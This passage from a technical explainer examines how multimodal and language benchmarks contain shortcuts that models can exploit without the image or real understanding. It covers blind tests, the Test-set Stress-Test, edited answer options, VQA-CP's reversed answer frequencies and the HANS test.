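Five random guesses at a yes/no question include at least one correct answer 96.9% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵), so marking 86.2% of these questions gives almost no information about them. The observed figures are lower than the guessing figures partly because the models left many questions unanswered. The 17.5% for open questions is much better evidence, since those answers are hard to get right by luck.

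Counting the questions a model gets right in at least one of several conditions can also overstate how many have shortcuts. In Wang and colleagues' tests on MedXpertQA-MM, where chance is 20%, GPT-5.4-nano scored 20.25% from the options alone and 24.80% from the text. It was right in at least one of the two conditions on 36.70% of the questions, 10 points more than its score with full input. Two independent sets of answers with those accuracies would include a correct answer to 40% of the questions, so the 36.70% isn't evidence that over a third of them have a text shortcut.

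Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, proposed a more careful method in October 2026. They collect answers from a group of models that receive the image, the text, both or neither, and use item response theory to estimate how likely a typical model is to answer each question correctly in each condition. If those probabilities are p_image, p_text, p_both and p_none, the question gets four scores:

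- redundant (either input is enough) = the smaller of p_image and p_text, minus p_none
- visual = p_image minus the larger of p_text and p_none
- textual = p_text minus the larger of p_image and p_none
- synergistic (the model needs both) = p_both minus the larger of p_image and p_text

The highest score determines the question's type. If a typical model has a 25% chance of answering correctly with neither input, 30% with the image, 70% with the text and 75% with both, the scores are 5, −40, 40 and 5 points, so the question is textual. Another question asks for the capital of Wyoming and includes a map that highlights the state. Zhang and colleagues' method classed it as redundant because the model can identify the state from either the wording or the map.

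The method also estimates how much information about the answer the image and the text contain, and uses that estimate to adjust the result from the models' answers. To test it, people labelled 3,000 questions from three benchmarks by which input they needed. Simple differences in accuracy between conditions matched these labels 41.5% of the time on average, and the full method matched them 61.3% of the time, compared with 25% for labels picked at random. Because the full method's labels still differ from people's on nearly four questions in ten, it is better suited to finding questions for a person to check than to deciding which ones to delete. Its results also depend on the models used. Zhang and colleagues warn that if those models are bad at reading diagrams of molecules, for example, the method may overstate how many questions need both inputs.

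### Why success without the image doesn't prove that a model ignores it

A model that answers "green" to "What color are the trees?" without a photograph may still use the photograph when it has one. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) restates the general rule that success with partial input shows that a cue exists, not that models use it. The model's answer to the full question doesn't show whether it used the photograph either, because "green" is correct in both cases. *Mirage Probes* (2026), which looks for signs of reliance on text inside models, acknowledges that this reliance can't be observed directly from an answer given with the image present, so it compares each model's responses with and without the image instead. Matching responses are a reason for suspicion, but a model that uses the image properly will also give matching responses whenever its answer without the image happened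 to be right. Changing the image so that the usual answer becomes wrong is a more direct test.

The gap can also understate how much the image affects a model, because it is the difference between gains and losses. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right without the images and 600 right with them. Adding the images may have corrected 100 answers and made none wrong, or corrected 300 and made 200 wrong. The gap is 10 points either way, but in the second case the images changed the outcome on half the questions. An evaluator who has saved the result for each question can report gains and losses separately.

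### Shortcuts that a blind test misses

A blind score near chance doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a shortcut may need both parts of the input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) proves this with a dataset built for the purpose. Starting from natural language inference questions, the researchers put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that only the pair identified the correct label. The following arrangement, with invented code words, has the same property:

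| | Hypothesis contains "red" | Hypothesis contains "blue" | Hypothesis contains "gold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise contains "oak"** | Implies | Contradicts | Neither |
| **Premise contains "elm"** | Contradicts | Neither | Implies |
| **Premise contains "ash"** | Neither | Implies | Contradicts |

A model that sees only "oak" or only "red" can't rule out any of the three labels, but one that sees both can look up the answer and get every question right without understanding either sentence. Tests with only the premise or only the hypothesis would therefore not detect the code words.

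Images in real benchmarks can contain shortcuts that disappear from the test when the image is withheld. One example is the arrow on a medical scan mentioned earlier, which a model can follow only if it receives the image. Wang and colleagues screened 13,940 medical images and found arrows, circles or other added markings on 4,970 of them. Many of these markings are a proper part of the question, so the count shows how often models could use a marking as a shortcut, not how often they do. Giving a model the image and options without the question can reveal some of these cases, because a marking may still point to the answer. But a correct answer in this condition doesn't show whether the model followed the arrow or recognized the disease.

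A low blind score may also reflect the model more than the benchmark. A prompted model can fail because it declines to guess or because it hasn't seen enough of the benchmark to learn its regularities, so some researchers train text-only models to guess.

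## Training a text-only model to find learnable shortcuts

A prompted blind test can miss patterns that a model would have to learn from the benchmark. Developers often train models on questions that resemble those in popular benchmarks, so an evaluator also needs to know how much a model could learn from such questions.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, only the answer options from text benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, where random guessing scores about 10%, the model scored 23% when prompted and 41% after fine-tuning on options from the same benchmark.

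A benchmark that looks safer in a prompted test can even be easier for a trained model to guess. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. Earlier researchers found that models could score up to 70% on it from the options alone, and made a smaller version, GoldenSwag, on which prompted models do worse when they see only the options. After fine-tuning, however, Qwen3-4B scored 93% on GoldenSwag from the options alone, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

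### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown and colleagues developed the Test-set Stress-Test (TsT) to find learnable patterns in image and video benchmarks. It trains a text-only model, the probe, on the test set itself, but never scores the probe on a question it trained on. The procedure has five steps:

1. Remove the images or video, leaving the questions and any answer options.
2. Split the questions into five parts, called folds.
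3. Train the probe on four folds, with the correct answers, and have it answer the questions in the fifth.
4. Start again from the untrained probe with a different fold held out, until every question has been in the held-out fold once.
5. Give all the questions to the untrained probe and subtract its score from the trained one.

The result for the whole benchmark is:

TsT gain = trained blind score − untrained blind score

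Each question also gets a bias score, s(x). For a multiple-choice question, this is the trained probe's confidence in the correct answer when the question was in the held-out fold. Subtracting the untrained probe's confidence gives Δs(x), the part of the score that came from training.

Suppose the untrained probe assigns a probability of 25% to the correct answer to one question, and the trained probe assigns it 80%. Then s(x) is 0.80 and Δs(x) is 0.55, so the probe learned something from the other questions that helped with this one. On a second question, both probabilities are 85%. Here s(x) is higher, but Δs(x) is zero because the probe could answer without the image before training. Sorting by s(x) ranks both questions high, while sorting by Δs(x) ranks only the first high.

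The text-only model can be trained on the test set because its only purpose is to expose weaknesses in the questions. Training on the test set is normally a serious error because it makes a model's score meaningless. Brown and colleagues prefer the test set to a separate collection of similar questions because some patterns arise by accident from how the designers picked or filtered that particular set.

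### Learned patterns and prior knowledge

The gains were 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, 13.1 on CV-Bench and 4.1 on VideoMME (a general test of video understanding), with a loss of 0.7 on MMMU. VSI-Bench and CV-Bench build their questions from templates, so the same wording and objects recur often. One VSI-Bench question type asks for the order in which objects first appear in a video. The clock comes fourth in all 50 correct answers that include one. A probe trained on four fifths of the questions can learn this pattern and use it to answer the rest by picking the option with the clock fourth.

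The near-zero gain on MMMU shows only that the probe learned nothing useful from the benchmark's other questions. It had few to learn from, since the validation set has 900 questions in 30 subjects, which leaves about 24 per subject for training, and what helps with a chemistry question is unlikely to help with one in art history. The result doesn't show that the questions need their figures, because GPT-4o, a much larger model than the probe, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without them. A model that already knows a lot of chemistry can still answer a chemistry question from its text. GPT-4o may also have seen some of the questions in training, which would raise its blind score too.

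Conversely, a prompted test can make two benchmarks look equally resistant to guessing when training reveals a difference. MMStar is a benchmark of questions selected because they should require the image. In the prompted blind test, its results are similar to those for the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. After training, the probe gained 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

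Training can raise the text-only model's score even without a shortcut, because it also teaches the model the expected form of an answer. An untrained model may answer a question about size with a sentence, a range or the wrong unit, and lose marks it would have earned by giving one number in centimetres. Comparing the trained score with both the untrained score and the majority baseline helps to separate this effect from shortcuts, since the baseline always gives the most common answer in the right form.

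### Guessing the size of an object

The largest question type in VSI-Bench, with 953 of its 5,130 questions, asks for the longest dimension of an object in centimetres. The benchmark scores these answers by mean relative accuracy, which gives partial credit for close answers. The score is the share of ten limits (50%, 45% and so on down to 5% of the true size) that the answer's error is below.

Suppose a program always guesses an object's average size. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm, with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm. If the dishwasher in the video measures 93.8 cm, the guess is off by 3.6%, which is within all ten limits, so the program gets full marks. Ceiling lights average 71.8 cm, with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm. For a 127.6 cm light, the error is 44%, which meets only the two loosest limits, so the program scores 20%. For a 16 cm light, it scores zero.

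To measure how accurate this can make a model across the whole question type, Brown and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. For each question, they gave it the object's name and five statistics about that kind of object, including its average size on a logarithmic scale. They calculated these statistics from the four training folds only. The forest reached a mean relative accuracy of 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for the frequency baseline, which uses only how common each answer is.

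A random forest is less powerful than a language model, but it is easier to inspect. One common measure, Gini importance, divides the credit for the forest's predictions among its inputs, in shares that add up to 1. The average size of the object named in the question had a share of 0.968, so the forest was mostly predicting that average. Designers can drop objects that hardly vary in size, such as dishwashers, washers and kettles, or choose examples of each object with a wider range of sizes.

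The forest's score is also a better comparison for a model than the frequency baseline. A model that scores 60% on object size is 30 points above that baseline but no better than a program that has learned the usual size of each object.

### Keeping the answers out of the training folds

The method works only if the probe has no access to the answers in the held-out fold. Label leakage, where information about those answers reaches the probe by mistake, is easy to cause when someone designs the inputs by hand, as with the random forest. For CV-Bench, one possible input was how often a question's correct answer had also been correct for the same pair of objects in the training folds. This input leaks the label even though the frequencies come from the training folds, because the evaluator must know the correct answer to the held-out question to know which frequency to look up. Brown and colleagues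 exclude inputs of this kind from the forest's reported scores.

Answers can also leak between related questions. VSI-Bench asks many questions about each filmed scene. Suppose one question asks for the order in which a backpack, a heater, a sofa and a television appear in a video, and another asks the same about the heater, the sofa, the television and a lamp. A probe trained on the first question has already seen much of the answer to the second. A model being evaluated on the benchmark doesn't normally receive the answers to other questions about the scene, so the probe's success on the second question is little evidence of how easy the benchmark is to game.

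Putting all the questions about a scene in the same fold prevents the problem. When Brown and colleagues grouped the folds this way, the trained probe's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. The lower figure is the better estimate of what a model could learn from other scenes. It is only about 5 points above the 34.0% from always giving the most common answers, which suggests that much of what the probe learns about VSI-Bench is which answers are common.

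The same problem may have inflated a result from Chandak and colleagues. When a benchmark had no training set, they trained a model on a random half of the test questions and tested it on the other half. On MMMU-Pro, their model scored 51% from the options alone, compared with about 10% for guessing. They had combined the benchmark's standard and vision subsets, which present the same questions as text and as screenshots. A random split can put the two copies of a question in different halves, so the model could recognize a list of options it had trained on. Keeping both copies in the same half would show how well the model scores without this overlap.

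### The same shortcuts in ordinary training

Models can learn these patterns without training on the test set. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 questions by the same rules as VSI-Bench, using scenes from the training portions of the same source datasets. They then fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that handles video, and tested it on VSI-Bench with and without the video:

| | With video (%) | Without video (%) | Gap (points) |
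|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Change | +20.4 | +18.8 | +1.6 |

The model improved almost as much without the video as with it, so the 20.4-point gain in the first column is weak evidence that it became much better at understanding space. A blind test that only prompts the model can also be falsely reassuring. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 25.9% without the video, below the 34.0% from giving the most common answers, because it hadn't yet learned what those answers were.

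The experiment shows that a 20-point improvement on VSI-Bench isn't, by itself, evidence of a 20-point improvement in visual ability. The model may still have learned something about vision, even though the gains were similar with and without video. It may have corrected different questions in each case, and it might also have learned from the video to answer some of the questions it learned to answer from text.

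Only two of the seven model versions that Brown and colleagues tested on VSI-Bench scored above 34.0% without the video. They were the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video and an early version of Cambrian-S, a model designed for spatial questions about video. This version of Cambrian-S scored 46.9% without the video and 66.1% with it, the widest gap of the seven. A model can evidently learn a benchmark's patterns while also getting better at using the video.

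*Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) trained one copy of the model InternVL3-8B on 800,000 examples with their images and another on the same examples without the images. The table shows how much each copy gained on five benchmarks of spatial understanding.

| Benchmark | Gain from training with images (points) | Gain from text-only training (points) | Text-only gain as a share of the other |
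|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 18.8 | 8.1 | 43% |
| ViewSpatial | 13.9 | 5.5 | 40% |
| SITE | 6.6 | 1.4 | 21% |
| MindCube-Tiny | 15.4 | 2.7 | 18% |
| MMSI-Bench | 8.4 | 0.2 | 2% |

On VSI-Bench, text alone produced more than two fifths of the gain, a much smaller share than in the LLaVA-Video experiment. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Brown and colleagues trained a single model with video and then removed the video at test time. Their training questions also followed VSI-Bench's own rules, so they probably contained more of its patterns.

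The paper concludes that MMSI-Bench is highly resistant to language shortcuts. That may be right, but the text-only model was trained on other data, so the experiment would miss any patterns specific to MMSI-Bench. A stress test on MMSI-Bench itself would be a better check.

### Guessers trained on medical questions

Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images, to answer questions about chest X-rays. They used 100,000 questions from the public training set of ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on topics such as whether a finding is present, where it is and which diagnosis fits. On test questions held out from training, the model beat all the leading image-capable models in the comparison. It also beat radiologists, who could see the X-rays, by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA,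 so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

The comparison is uneven because the text-only model had trained on 100,000 questions of exactly this kind and the radiologists had not. Some of its advantage may come from learning which findings are common among these patients, and some from how the question writers worded correct and incorrect options. In either case, a high score on ReXVQA does not show that a model can read a chest X-ray, especially if the model trained on ReXVQA's public questions.

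Wang and colleagues trained two guessers for their audit of six medical datasets. The options-only guesser, built on Qwen3.5-4B, received the answer options and the name of the dataset. The second, built on the larger Qwen3.5-9B, received the question and the options. Both also received simple facts about the options, such as their lengths and whether they contained numbers or words like "always", but no images. The researchers kept the 3,743 evaluation questions out of the training data by checking both identifiers and text.

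| Dataset | Random guessing (%) | Options-only guesser (%) | Question-and-options guesser (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBOSS | 17.24 | 32.96 | 87.78 |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | 24.95 | 51.66 | 70.16 |
| MedThinkVQA | 20.00 | 57.78 | 54.72 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 20.00 | 26.46 | 34.36 |
| MMMU, health and medicine | 25.95 | 33.93 | 47.67 |
| NEJM Image Challenge | 20.00 | 34.49 | 56.12 |
| **All six** | 22.13 | 38.12 | 53.75 |

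Including the dataset name in the input makes the options-only score harder to interpret. The correct option is the longest one in 41.7% of MedThinkVQA questions, about twice the rate expected by chance, but in only 24.9% of the NEJM questions. A guesser given the name can therefore rely on length for MedThinkVQA and largely ignore it for NEJM. A model taking the test normally isn't given the name, although it might recognize a dataset by its style. Training a second copy of the guesser without the names would show how much they contributed to the score.

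On MedThinkVQA, the options-only guesser scored 3 points higher than the guesser that also had the question. Adding the question can't lower the best possible score, so the second guesser must have failed to learn something from the options that the first one learned. This may be because the options-only guesser trained on far more examples (about 485,000, compared with 71,000).

Training doesn't guarantee a higher score than prompting a stronger model. The question-and-options guesser scored 53.75%, almost the same as the 53.96% average for the audit's open models when prompted without the image, although that average covers all 7,706 questions. The guesser's 87.78% on AMBOSS could come from medical knowledge the model already had, patterns it learned in training, or both. The same model's score on the same questions before training would help to separate these explanations, so the stress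 test subtracts it.

### How much the result depends on the probe

A trained probe that beats the baselines shows that usable patterns exist, but a probe that fails may have missed them. In theory, the best possible options-only score depends on how much correct options as a group differ from incorrect ones. Chandak and colleagues point out that any single trained model gives only a lower bound on that difference.

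Two probes of TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, gave bounds that were far apart. One version of the benchmark pairs each true answer with a false one. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) used logistic regression, a simple classifier, on six surface features of each answer, such as its length, its amount of hedging and whether it opens with a negation. Without the question, the classifier told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. Most of the signal came from negation, which opens 25% of the true answers and only 6% of the false ones. Chandak and colleagues' fine-tuned language model reached 83% on the two-option version. Some of the difference arises because the language model saw both answers side by side, while the simple classifier judged each one alone. An advantage of the simple classifier is that a benchmark designer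 can see which features it relied on.

The stress test's results have also changed with its set-up. The first version of Brown and colleagues' paper, from November 2025, used Qwen2.5-7B as the probe and reported gains of 31.4 points on VSI-Bench, 33.3 on CV-Bench, 6.4 on VideoMME and 8.6 on MMMU. The current version uses Qwen2-7B, and its set-up may differ in other ways too. The template-based benchmarks have the largest gains in both versions, but the estimate for MMMU went from a clear gain to slightly below zero. Each gain therefore applies to one benchmark and one probe, and evaluators should name the probe when they report it.

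Scores for individual questions are less stable than scores for whole benchmarks. Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B as the probe and ranked VSI-Bench's questions again by Δs(x). The two rankings had a correlation of 0.58 and shared 59.7% of their top 1,000 questions, compared with about 21% expected by chance. Changing the random forest's settings had little effect by comparison.

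Results from the language model and the forest differed even more. Brown and colleagues used each to select the most biased questions for removal, 200 with the language model and 1,000 with the forest. The two sets shared only 68 questions, compared with about 39 expected for random selections of those sizes. The forest's set included 31.2% of the object-size questions, and the language model's included 0.4%. One likely reason is that Brown and colleagues ranked questions by s(x) for the forest and by Δs(x) for the language model. A language model may correctly predict the usual size of a dishwasher before it is trained on the benchmark, which gives the question a high s(x) but a low Δs(x).

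A probe's results are harder to interpret for question types with few examples. VSI-Bench has 194 route-planning questions, so a probe has only about 155 to learn from in each round. If its accuracy on that type doesn't improve, there may be no patterns to learn, or too few examples to learn them from. Developers who generate thousands of similar questions for training might still find a pattern that the probe missed.

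Like a prompted blind test, a text-only probe can't detect shortcuts in the images. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) examined benchmarks that test whether a model recognizes when an image doesn't contain enough information to answer a question. They trained small classifiers to predict whether each question was answerable from either the text or the image alone, keeping related questions in the same fold. On the MM-UPD benchmark, the text-only classifier was right 90.17% of the time and the image-only classifier 54.37%. On TUBench, the image-only classifier averaged 60.88% but reached 99.67% on questions about tables. TUBench's designers had made these questions unanswerable by blanking out cells, so the classifier only needed to detect a blank cell and didn't need to see the question.

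## Editing questions and changing which answers are common

A text-only probe can show that a benchmark contains a shortcut, but not whether another model uses it when given the whole question. To find out, a researcher can change the suspected cue and see whether the model's answers change too. One way is to edit individual questions to remove the cue without changing the correct answer. Another is to make different answers common in the test data than in the training data, so that a model that relies on the answers common in training will often be wrong.

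### Editing one cue at a time

In their audit of medical questions, Wang and colleagues edited three kinds of cue in the answer options. In the first, the correct option is the longest. In the second, the correct option is the only one that mentions a location, direction or source. In the third, an incorrect option, or distractor, is easy to rule out because it contains an absolute word such as "always" or "only".

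GPT-5.4 wrote the edits. The researchers accepted an edit only if it targeted the suspected cue, preserved the question's medical point and correct answer, and left a single best option. They kept every original question alongside its edited version. For length cues, an edit could change only one or two distractors and had to make at least one of them five or more characters longer than the correct option. Suppose the correct option is "Pulmonary embolism with infarction of the right lower lobe" and one distractor is "Lymphoma". An edit might lengthen the distractor to "Diffuse large B-cell lymphoma with spread to the mediastinal lymph nodes", so that the correct option is no longer the longest.

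Seventeen model configurations then answered both versions of each question 20 times, because a model can give different answers to the same question. The table shows the average changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for accuracy.

| Cue removed | Pairs | Accuracy | Choice of edited distractor | Choice of untouched distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 306 | −6.58 (−7.60 to −5.59) | +9.47 | −2.87 |
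| Absolute wording | 101 | −3.50 (−5.18 to −1.79) | +4.07 | −1.46 |
| Spatial wording | 101 | −4.77 (−5.86 to −3.70) | +2.63 | −0.69 |

For spatial wording, the last two columns cover only the 46 pairs in which nothing but the distractors changed.

Removing length cues lowered GPT-5.4's score by 1.8 points, which could be chance, but it lowered the scores of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano by 2.8 and 6.3 points. The largest drop was 10.7 points, for the small open model Qwen3.5-2B.

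The effect on a whole benchmark is smaller. The correct option is longer than every other option in 21.6% of the questions in the audit. If removing that cue lowered the score across those questions by 6.58 points, the overall score would fall by about 1.4 points. The real figure may be lower, because the researchers didn't choose the questions to edit at random. Length cues therefore explain little of the 54% that open models scored without the images in the same audit.

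### Whether the edits just made the questions harder

A model could also lose points because a longer, more detailed distractor is more convincing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may have changed the fluency, plausibility or difficulty of the options. Reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled option edits medically valid, so a few of the edited questions are probably flawed.

The last two columns of the table help to answer this objection. After the edits, models chose the lengthened distractor 9.47 points more often and the untouched ones 2.87 points less often, so they moved towards the option that had gained the cue, even from other wrong answers. If the edits had made the questions generally harder, the extra wrong answers should have spread across all the distractors.

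This pattern could also arise if the added detail made one distractor a better answer. To test for that, the researchers shortened the correct option and left every distractor unchanged. They then gave models only the options, without the question or image. The models chose the correct option 6.79 points less often. In 71 of the 306 questions, the correct option was no longer the longest after the edit. On those questions, the models chose the longest distractor 4.82 points more often, although its wording hadn't changed.

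Shortening the correct option might have made it less convincing, but that alone wouldn't explain why models favoured the longest distractor. If the 6.79 lost points had been spread evenly over three or four distractors, each would have gained about 2 points. This comparison is rough because the loss in those 71 questions may have been larger than average. The reverse test also only shows how models choose when they aren't given the question and have more reason to rely on length.

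The evidence for spatial wording is weaker because some of those edits also made a distractor the longest option, which is a second cue. In the 39 pairs that remain after excluding these edits, the edited distractor gained 2.70 points relative to the untouched ones, with an interval from 0.49 to 4.99. A useful further control would be to reword distractors to a similar extent without adding any of the suspected cues. If accuracy fell as much, that would show that the added cues did not cause the original drop.

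Matched edits can also test cues inside images, which a blind test removes along with the rest of the image. Wang and colleagues removed arrows, circles and similar marks from 200 medical images and tested each version ten times. Without the marks, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 3.75 points, while GPT-5.4 lost only 0.05. Two MedGemma configurations referred to the marks in about 41% of their explanations, yet their average accuracy rose by 0.23 points when the marks were removed. A model may therefore mention a cue without needing it to find the answer.

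### Giving the training and test sets different common answers

Matched edits test cues in individual questions. To test reliance on the usual answer for a whole question type, Agrawal and colleagues rearranged VQA into a dataset called VQA-CP, for "changing priors". They first grouped questions with the same opening words and the same correct answer. For example, "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" went into the same group if both answers were "white", but into different groups if one was "white" and the other "black".

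They then assigned each whole group to either the training set or the test set. They picked the groups with a greedy procedure, which makes the best available choice at each step, so that the training set covered as many of the test set's words and answers as possible. Training questions about colour might therefore involve mostly white and red objects, and test questions mostly black ones. The word "black" would still appear in other training questions, so a model that had learned to recognize colours should be able to adapt.

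VQA-CP v2 uses the second version of VQA and has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. The table compares percentage scores on ordinary VQA v2 and VQA-CP v2, with models trained separately for each.

| Method | Dataset | Yes/no | Number | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for each opening | VQA v2 | 64.42 | 26.95 | 8.76 | 32.06 |
| | VQA-CP v2 | 19.36 | 11.70 | 2.39 | 8.76 |
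| Question-only model | VQA v2 | 67.95 | 30.97 | 27.20 | 43.01 |
| | VQA-CP v2 | 35.09 | 11.63 | 7.11 | 15.95 |
| MCB | VQA v2 | 77.91 | 37.47 | 51.76 | 59.71 |
| | VQA-CP v2 | 41.01 | 11.96 | 40.57 | 36.33 |

MCB lost 37 points on yes/no questions, 26 on number questions and only 11 on "other" questions. Its 41.01% on yes/no questions is worse than random guessing, which suggests that it was still relying on answer frequencies that no longer applied. The much smaller loss on "other" questions suggests that it relied more on the image for those.

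A model whose score falls on VQA-CP may still be using the images. Like the model in the earlier purplish bus example, it may be combining visual evidence with how often each answer appeared in training, which works badly when those frequencies reverse. VQA-CP therefore measures how well a model handles a particular change in its data rather than its overall visual ability.

### Scoring well by guessing in reverse

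VQA-CP became the standard test for methods meant to reduce reliance on a question's wording. But Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that the new split had created its own shortcut. Answers common in training were rare in the test, and vice versa, so a program could score well by favouring answers that were rare in training.

Suppose "yes" is the correct answer to 80% of the training questions with a certain opening but only 20% of the test questions. A program that guesses according to the training frequencies says "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. Its expected score on the test is:

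(0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 32%

Inverted guessing weights each answer by 1 divided by its training frequency. The weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 for "yes" and 1/0.2 = 5 for "no", so the program says "yes" 20% of the time and "no" 80% of the time. Its expected score is:

(0.2 × 0.2) + (0.8 × 0.8) = 68%

The program's score has more than doubled, although it uses only the opening words of the question and not the image. Always answering "no" would score even higher, at 80%.

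Teney and colleagues tried both kinds of guessing on VQA-CP v2, along with a standard model and two simple modifications of it. One modification discards the model's highest-scoring answer and uses the second-highest. The other also trains the model on questions paired with random images and penalizes high scores for the correct answer on those pairs. This penalty resembles several published methods. The researchers tested everything on the official test set and on 8,000 questions held out from the training set, where answer frequencies match those in training.

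| Method | Test: yes/no | Test: number | Test: other | Held-out: yes/no | Held-out: number | Held-out: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guessing | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 70.10 | 32.79 | 10.55 |
| Inverted guessing | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 55.36 | 11.12 | 0.00 |
| Standard model | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 79.45 | 49.59 | 55.66 |
| Preferred answer banned | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 44.12 | 25.00 | 20.85 |
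| Strong random-image penalty | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 64.22 | 34.40 | 50.46 |

The best published methods in their comparison scored 72.78% on yes/no questions and 31.12% on number questions. Inverted guessing beat both, scoring 83.25% and 49.30%. It scored almost zero on other questions, which have too many possible answers for a random guess to succeed. Its overall score was only 31.81%, below the standard model's 38.82%, so the problem is visible only in the scores by type.

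Banning the standard model's top-ranked answer nearly doubled its yes/no score, from 42.98% to 82.44%. For most yes/no questions, the ban switches the model's answer from yes to no or from no to yes. A method that had learned to avoid common training answers could make a similar gain without using images any better.

Changing which answers are common between training and test makes some published breakdowns hard to interpret. KV and Mittal (2020), in *Reducing Language Biases in Visual Question Answering with Visually-Grounded Question Encoder*, combined each word of a question with related parts of the image before the model processed the question as a whole. On VQA-CP v2, accuracy on questions that begin "Do you" rose from 30.7% to 93.19%, while accuracy on "How many" questions rose only from 12.91% to 19.65%. Most "Do you" questions in the training set have the answer "no", so a program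 that always answered "yes" would probably do well on the test. The gain may come from better use of the image, as KV and Mittal argue, but the 93.19% score can't establish that.

### Why the usual checks missed the problem

VQA-CP has no official validation set, so many researchers used the test set to choose their settings and decide when to stop training. The training data contains no evidence that the answer frequencies will reverse in the test set. But a researcher who tries many settings and keeps the one with the best test score will tend to pick one that makes the model reverse them, perhaps without noticing.

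Raising the weight of the random-image penalty from 5 to 12 increased the overall test score from 51.15% to 55.37%, so a researcher who looked only at that score would choose the heavier penalty. The yes/no and number scores rose, but the score on other questions fell from 45.99% to 44.20%, and accuracy on the held-out questions fell from 59.28% to 54.24%.

Most researchers checked that their methods still worked on ordinary data by training a second copy of the model on VQA v2. That dataset pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers, which makes "yes" and "no" about equally common. If each is correct half the time, inverting the frequencies changes nothing. Inverted guessing scored 64.11% on yes/no questions in VQA v2, close to the 65.55% for ordinary guessing, but it trailed ordinary guessing by 15 points on the questions held out from VQA-CP's training set.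 The second copy therefore seemed to work because there was little imbalance in its training data to reverse.

Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both the VQA-CP test set and a random 8,000 questions held out from its training set. They also advise researchers to tune simple baselines as carefully as new methods and to average small improvements over several training runs. For VQA-CP, they suggest analysing only the "other" questions, since these are much harder to guess. When they trained only on those questions, a moderate random-image penalty raised the test score from 45.96% to 47.95% and lowered the held-out score from 59.14% to 56.89%, a far smaller effect than the one seen in the overall scores. However, results that leave out yes/no and number questions provide no evidence about abilities such as counting.

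### Two halves of an average

A researcher can also write new test questions for which a suspected shortcut gives the right answer half the time. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this for natural language inference with a test called HANS. They suspected that models assume a premise implies any hypothesis made from the same words. This assumption gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer when the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

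HANS tests three versions of this rule:

- Lexical overlap: the premise implies any sentence made from its words.
- Subsequence: the premise implies any unbroken run of its words, such as "the actor danced" in "The doctor near the actor danced".
- Constituent: the premise implies any complete grammatical unit within it, such as "the artist slept" in "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

For each rule, McCoy and colleagues generated 5,000 sentence pairs where the rule gives the right answer and 5,000 where it doesn't. They tested four models trained on MNLI, a standard dataset for this task. DA ignores word order, ESIM processes words in sequence, SPINN uses grammatical structure, and BERT was first trained on a large amount of general text. The table gives accuracy in percent.

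| Model | MNLI | Implied: overlap | Implied: subsequence | Implied: constituent | Not implied: overlap | Not implied: subsequence | Not implied: constituent | HANS average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 51 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 55 |

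The models nearly always answered that the premise implied the hypothesis, even though their average scores look like random guessing. Splitting the results by rule alone would also hide this, since BERT would score 56%, 52% and 57% on the three rules. The pattern appears only when the scores are also split by correct answer.

General difficulty can't explain why models were almost always right on one half of HANS and wrong on the other. The questions are harder than MNLI's for ordinary readers, but online workers did about equally well on both halves, scoring 75% when the premise implied the hypothesis and 77% when it didn't. Three linguists averaged 97% overall. The training data is a more likely cause, because MNLI has 2,158 examples that support the overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples built from the HANS templates to the training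 data, BERT scored 100% on all six parts. It could evidently learn the distinction, though it may have learned some of the templates rather than a general rule.

Results on the "not implied" questions can vary a lot between training runs. In *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, a standard BERT model scored 84.61% on MNLI and 52.41% on HANS. On the overlap questions where the premise didn't imply the hypothesis, it scored 9.53%, with a spread of ±9.78 points. Researchers comparing models on a small part of a test like this need several training runs of each model.

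### Reordering and replacing answer options

Reordering multiple-choice options is one of the simplest edits because it doesn't change the question's meaning. Recent results range from almost no effect to a very large one, partly because researchers measure different things.

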